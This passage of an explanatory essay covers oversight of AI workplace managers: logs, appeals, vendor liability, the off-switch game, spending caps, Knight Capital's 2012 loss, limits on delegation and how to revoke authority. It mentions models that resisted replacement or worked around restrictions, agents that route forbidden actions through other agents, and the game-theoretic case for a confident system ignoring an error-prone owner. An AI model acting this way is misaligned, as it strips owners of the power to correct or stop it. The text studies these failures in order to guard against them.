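With a full record, the employer can test the agent's explanation. Suppose the agent proposes dismissing a picker, citing her lateness, and again proposes dismissal in 90 of 100 reruns of the same file. When the employer deletes the late arrivals, the agent still proposes dismissal in 86 of 100 reruns. When the employer instead deletes only a note about sick leave, the number drops to 20. The recommendation therefore depended mainly on the sick leave, which could make the dismissal unlawful. The employer can run this test only while the vendor still offers the original model.

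A log detailed enough for this test contains the picker's complaints, her private messages to the manager and details about her health, so the employer has to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it. The AI manager should not be able to edit it. Problems in the log also go unnoticed until someone has a reason to open it, and in personnel matters that reason is usually a complaint.

### What appeals reveal

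Workers who lose a platform account at least know that they have lost it. In the Human Rights Watch survey in Texas, nearly half of the deactivated workers said they were later cleared, which is the best sign that appeals find mistakes the platforms' own checks miss. That share is not an error rate, because some blameless workers never appeal and a company may reinstate a driver simply to fill a shortage.

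The success rate also depends on how hard it is to appeal. Suppose two platforms each close 100 accounts, 40 of them wrongly. On both, reviewers reinstate 60% of the blameless workers who appeal and 10% of the others. At the first platform an appeal takes five minutes, so all 40 blameless workers appeal, along with 40 of the rest. The reviewers reinstate 28 of the 80, or 35%. At the second it takes weeks of phone calls, and only 20 blameless workers and two others persist. The reviewers reinstate 12 of the 22, or 55%. The second platform has the higher success rate even though it corrects half as many mistakes, 12 rather than 24. A regulator who saw only these percentages might wrongly conclude that the second platform's software was worse or that its appeals were better.

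Seattle has one of the most detailed laws on appeals against deactivation by app-based platforms. Since January 2025, platforms there have had to publish the grounds for deactivation, give most workers notice and the records behind the decision, and let them challenge it, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. Fair Work Center's *Deactivation Resources* puts the notice period at 14 days and says workers are entitled to reinstatement and back pay if the company can't justify its decision.

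The notice period may be worth as much as the appeal. A driver who earns $800 a week and waits three weeks for a successful appeal loses $2,400 if the platform closes her account before hearing it. If she gets two weeks' notice and appeals immediately, she misses only one week of work and loses $800, which back pay should return. She also gets the records while she can still remember the disputed trip.

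Uber and Instacart tried to block the ordinance on free-speech grounds, but a divided federal appeals court ruled against them on 4 March 2026, as The Race to the Bottom's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Seattle’s App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* reports. A bigger limitation is that the law itself lets the city enforce only certain procedures until 31 May 2027, according to the office's *Deactivation Compliant*. The city can penalise a platform that failed to send a notice, but it cannot yet investigate whether the deactivation was justified, so its enforcement so far cannot show how often platforms deactivate the wrong people.

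### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants are in a weaker position than deactivated drivers, because rejection letters rarely mention software and few employers offer an appeal. Some have gone to court instead. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports that the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* alleges Workday's software screened him out before any employer considered him. The case tests whether the company that sells the software can be liable for discrimination, or only the employers who use it.

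In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims against Workday, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The claims going ahead include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law, according to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. Workday had argued that California's civil-rights laws did not apply to it. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called the argument "odd" and said it would expose a company based in California to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries. These rulings allow the claims to proceed but do not establish that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

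Vendor liability matters because an employer may be unable to see the problem. Suppose a vendor's software selects 20% of men and 18% of women with the same qualifications. The ratio is 0.9, so every audit clears the guideline, and a warehouse with 200 applicants of each sex could not distinguish the gap from chance. A vendor that serves 100 such warehouses has data on 20,000 applicants of each sex, enough to show that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. By then the software has rejected 400 women it would have selected if they had been men. Local Law 144 puts its duties on the employer, although Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the vendor's training data. A lawsuit can force a vendor to disclose such data.

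Legislators are moving towards shared liability as well. California's 2025 rules widen the definition of an employer's "agent", which makes it easier to hold vendors responsible. Colorado's new law divides liability for discrimination according to fault (Seyfarth, *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law*, 2026). An employer that chose a harsh cutoff and a vendor that trained a biased model could each pay for their own part, if the records show what each of them did.

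### Ranking the three

Appeals have better evidence of finding wrong dismissals than audits or records do, although that evidence is self-reported. An appeal can bring out facts that no log contains, but wrong decisions go unnoticed when the people affected give up on appealing.

Audits come second. New York's audits, though flawed, found ratios below the guideline in more than half of cases, and no applicant could have discovered those gaps from her own rejection. But audits detect only differences between groups, and Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. In hiring, audits still rank above appeals because so few rejected applicants know they have anything to appeal against.

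Records rank last of the three because there is little evidence that people find mistakes through logs unless they are already looking for one. An employer should still start with records, because it can commission an audit or hear an appeal months after a dismissal, but it can't go back and record what the system read.

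## How authority can be limited and withdrawn

An owner can learn from audits, records and appeals that her system decides badly, but to stop it she needs limits on what it can do while it runs and a way to withdraw its authority. Both are easier if the system has no reason to resist, so theorists have asked when a system would not disable its own off-switch.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

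Suppose an AI manager is considering a large order of winter stock. It estimates a 0.6 probability that the order will gain the owner 10 and a 0.4 probability that it will cost her 8. If it acts alone, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If it waits for her decision, and she can always tell a good order from a bad one, she approves only good orders and the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 3.2 is the expected loss she prevents. A system that aims only at her benefit therefore does better by preserving her ability to stop it.

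Real owners make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the order is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 9.2e. That falls to 2.8 when e is 3.2/9.2, or about 35%. Beyond that point the system serves her better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off-switch. (Their own human errs less often when more is at stake. The fixed error rate here is closer to the version in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025).)

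A reviewer may be better at stopping bad orders than at approving good ones. With these payoffs, waiting for her review is worthwhile if the share of bad orders she stops is at least 1.9 times the share of good orders she blocks.

The main objection is that a system sure of its objective has no reason to defer to its owner. If it is certain that the order is worth 10, waiting for a perfect owner also yields 10, and waiting for an owner who sometimes errs yields less. Even a system that is 99% sure should stop deferring once the owner errs more than about 0.8% of the time. Designers can't fix this by making the system doubt everything, because an under-confident system is of little use, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also find.

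The result needs several other assumptions:

- The system must have the right picture of the owner, a weakness that *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses. If she errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5.1, but a system that believes she errs 40% of the time will value it at 2.3 and act alone.
- The owner must know something the system doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a system that sees everything the human sees has no incentive to defer. By that logic, a supervisor who reads only the system's own file gives it little reason to wait, while one who has talked to the picker does.
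- Her answer must be the system's only source of information about what she wants. Otherwise it might disable the switch, find out some other way, and then decide.
- The system must already be trying to serve her, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem.

In some later proposals, a system accepts correction without needing to be uncertain about anyone's preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites one, a 2025 framework by Nayebi.

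In tests, models have sometimes tried to avoid being replaced or worked around a restriction. An owner should therefore not rely on her system to stop when told, and needs limits that other software or other people enforce.

### Limits on spending

A spending cap stops a small fault from repeating until it becomes expensive. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's AI agent found a corrupted accounting record and kept trying to repair it. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software, which cost about $50,000. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a chief executive whose agent wasted that amount on computing over a weekend.

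The accounting agent's requests cost about $3.30 each, so a limit of $100 per purchase would never have stopped it. A limit of $500 an hour would have stopped it after about 150 requests. An owner needs both kinds of limit, because an hourly limit catches a run of small orders that each look reasonable, while a per-purchase limit is still needed to block a single absurd one. The cap also has to count orders the system has placed but not yet paid for. Even a good cap only limits how fast money is lost. If the system can spend $500 a day and somebody checks its purchases once a week, it can waste $3,500 before anyone notices.

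An organisation can also separate the power to propose a payment from the power to make it, so that one mistaken belief isn't enough to lose the money. If an AI manager accepts a forged invoice as real and has the power to pay it, the money is gone. If a separate program pays only suppliers on a list that the AI manager can't edit, and only after a shift leader confirms that the goods arrived, the forger has to deceive more than one party. Holmström makes a related distinction between access to read records and access to change them. A system that checks invoices needs to see the supplier's bank details but not to change them.

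An owner can require several people to approve the largest payments. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes grants of authority that are valid only if a set number of principals approve, and a firm could apply the same rule to any payment above $10,000.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American stockbroker Knight Capital had a limit on one of its trading accounts in 2012, but nothing enforced it, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The system was ordinary software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

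In late July, a technician installed new code on only seven of the system's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, the function stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and did not test the function again. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

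On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending out new orders for each of them. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to anything that could block an order. At that morning's average pace, Knight's positions grew by $2 million in about a second. The main monitoring tool relied entirely on people watching it. It did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Such a control would have exposed 212 orders turning into millions.

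Two simpler precautions might have prevented the episode. Knight could have required a second technician to check the installation, and it could have acted on the 97 emails its systems sent staff before the market opened. The emails named the old function in an error message, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff at Knight noticed the growing positions as soon as the market opened. They had no guidance on when to disconnect the system, so they looked for the fault while it went on trading. To try to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too. More people watching would hardly have helped, since even a five-minute discussion cost about $50 million. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013).

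### Time limits on dismissal

An automatic stop works better for spending than for dismissals, because each dismissal that gets through does its full harm. A waiting period, much like the notice Seattle requires before a deactivation, is more useful for dismissals. The dismissal takes effect perhaps two weeks after the picker and a named manager have heard about it, so she does not lose her job over a mistake that someone would have found within days, such as a faulty timesheet.

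A waiting period can fail in the same way as a veto, because a busy manager may let it run out. It is safer if the picker keeps her job unless a person hears from her and then confirms the dismissal.

Some cases, such as a suspected theft or a threat of violence, require removing the worker from the site immediately. Paid suspension lets the employer do this without making a final decision on weak evidence. The system switches off the picker's badge, her wages continue, and a person investigates. If the suspension were unpaid, she could miss her rent, just as if she had been dismissed. The suspension also needs an end date after which she returns to work, or the employer could leave her case undecided for months. Under the EU's platform rules, a system could only propose such a suspension.

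Paid suspension is expensive, so employers may not offer it unprompted. In the earlier example, 98 of the 278 flagged workers don't deserve dismissal. Suspending all 278 for two weeks at $800 a week each costs about $445,000. If the employer counts the worker's $25,000 loss from a wrongful dismissal as well as its own $5,000, the suspensions pay for themselves once they prevent 15 of the 98 wrongful dismissals. If it counts only its own loss, they have to prevent 89. A waiting period is cheaper because the picker goes on working, so it makes sense to keep suspension for urgent cases. The argument for both measures rests on this kind of reasoning, and it is not known how many mistakes two weeks would reveal in a real warehouse.

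### Authority the system cannot give itself

An AI manager should have no say in who reviews it, since it might choose lenient reviewers even without meaning to. The owner can draw reviewers at random from a list that the system can't change. The SEC took a similar precaution with Knight, which had to hire and pay for an outside consultant, but SEC staff could reject its choice.

The system should not control the reviewers' workload either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the firm has to slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers. Under such a rule, the supervisor with 60 proposed warnings could spend her hour on six of them, at ten minutes each, and the other 54 would wait.

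An AI manager may also pass work to other AI agents, or sub-agents, and each transfer could expand its authority. The standard remedy is to give a sub-agent only part of what its parent has. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for networks of agents, requires a sub-agent's permissions, budget and expiry date to stay within its parent's. It also requires the combined budgets of the sub-agents to stay within what the parent has left. Otherwise, a parent with $1,000 left could give $500 each to three sub-agents, which together could spend $1,500.

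When an agent delegates its authority, the conditions on that authority must also carry over. Under the rules in *Mandato* (2026), an action that needs a person's confirmation still needs it after being delegated. Otherwise an AI manager that may only propose dismissals could create a sub-agent that carries them out. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds limits that the agents cannot renegotiate on the length of the delegation chain and the number of irreversible actions it can take. Tomašev and colleagues would also restrict which permissions an agent may pass on, because an agent that is good at its own task may be a poor judge of whether another agent is trustworthy.

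An agent can also get around its limits by asking another agent to act for it. Suppose the rota agent isn't allowed to remove anyone from the payroll, but the payroll agent is. The rota agent asks the payroll agent to remove the picker, and the payroll agent complies. Reid and colleagues consider agents built on language models especially prone to this, because developers generally don't train them to question whether a request is authorised. Before every removal, the payroll agent's software should check that whoever asked for it currently has permission to remove that person, however official the message sounds.

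Learning could also change an agent's limits. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) argues that an agent may learn to act better within its limits, but that only explicit approval should change the limits themselves. If a rota agent finds that ignoring the cap on weekly hours gets better results, it should report this to the owner and keep to the cap. All these rules are only proposed designs, and they depend on someone having set the original permissions narrowly enough.

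### What it takes to revoke authority

Ferreira distinguishes between revoking a system's authority and shutting it down, and notes that different parties may hold the two powers. The warehouse owner can end the system's right to act for her, but the vendor may run the computers. She can cancel the company card and the system's passwords herself. She needs a contract that obliges the vendor to stop anything running on its computers when she asks.

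Stopping the main system may leave its sub-agents running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown reach every sub-agent automatically, and that each sub-agent have a limited lifespan in case the shutdown message doesn't arrive. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* notes that revoking a permission may not take effect immediately, and recommends short-lived permissions for risky actions. If the permission to pay suppliers expires every 15 minutes unless the owner's software renews it, a sub-agent that has lost contact can keep paying them for at most 15 minutes.

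The owner must also decide in advance what should happen to unfinished work. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the general point that the right way to shut down depends on the circumstances. In the warehouse, a sensible default would be to freeze pending dismissals and new orders but still pay wages and keep the last approved rota in force. A switch that cut everything off on payday would leave the pickers unpaid because of the system's fault, and the owner would hesitate to use it.

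The owner can reduce hesitation by writing down who may stop the system and when, which Knight had not done. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $2,000 in lost work, and a runaway system loses $50,000 before someone else would catch it. Stopping the system is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 4%. A shift leader who has to be nearly certain, or has to reach the owner first, will act far too late. Reid and colleagues would give reviewers the authority to stop an agent, reverse its staged actions or switch to manual work, in addition to approving or refusing.

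Once the system's authority is withdrawn, somebody has to run the warehouse. Managers who have lost practice will struggle, so Reid and colleagues suggest that people make a share of the decisions all along. Practice alone does not let them handle the volume. If the system makes 600 small decisions a day and a person needs ten minutes for each, replacing it takes 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 managers. Two managers could make 96 of the decisions. The owner therefore needs a simpler way of working to fall back on, such as a fixed weekly rota and standard orders, which two people can manage even if it costs more.

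Those two people need records that they can read without the system, showing which orders are outstanding, who has been promised leave and which complaints are waiting. They also need their own access to the bank account and the tills, which the employee at Andon Market lacked when Luna was offline. At Knight, staff could not quickly trace the positions that were piling up, because the account mixed trades from several sources. A daily copy of the essential records, stored where neither the AI manager nor the vendor can change it, would avoid most of these problems.

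The owner can only find out whether the plan works by rehearsing it. She might switch the system off at one site on a quiet day and time how long people take to produce a rota, pay a supplier and answer a picker's complaint. If they can't log in to the payroll software, it is better to find out then than during a real failure. The rehearsal also gives her an up-to-date figure for what it would cost to do without the system.

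Rehearsals can also cause losses. In October 2011, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend. One of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and one of them did so less than ten months later. An owner should start with a single site, keep test data away from live accounts, and look for the same weakness elsewhere whenever a rehearsal goes wrong.

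Withdrawing an AI system's authority does not reverse its earlier decisions. If the owner withdraws it because the system did not account for the heavy aisle, the pickers dismissed as a result are still out of work. She has to find every dismissal that the faulty version proposed, have a person reopen each case, and offer jobs or compensation to those who should have stayed.
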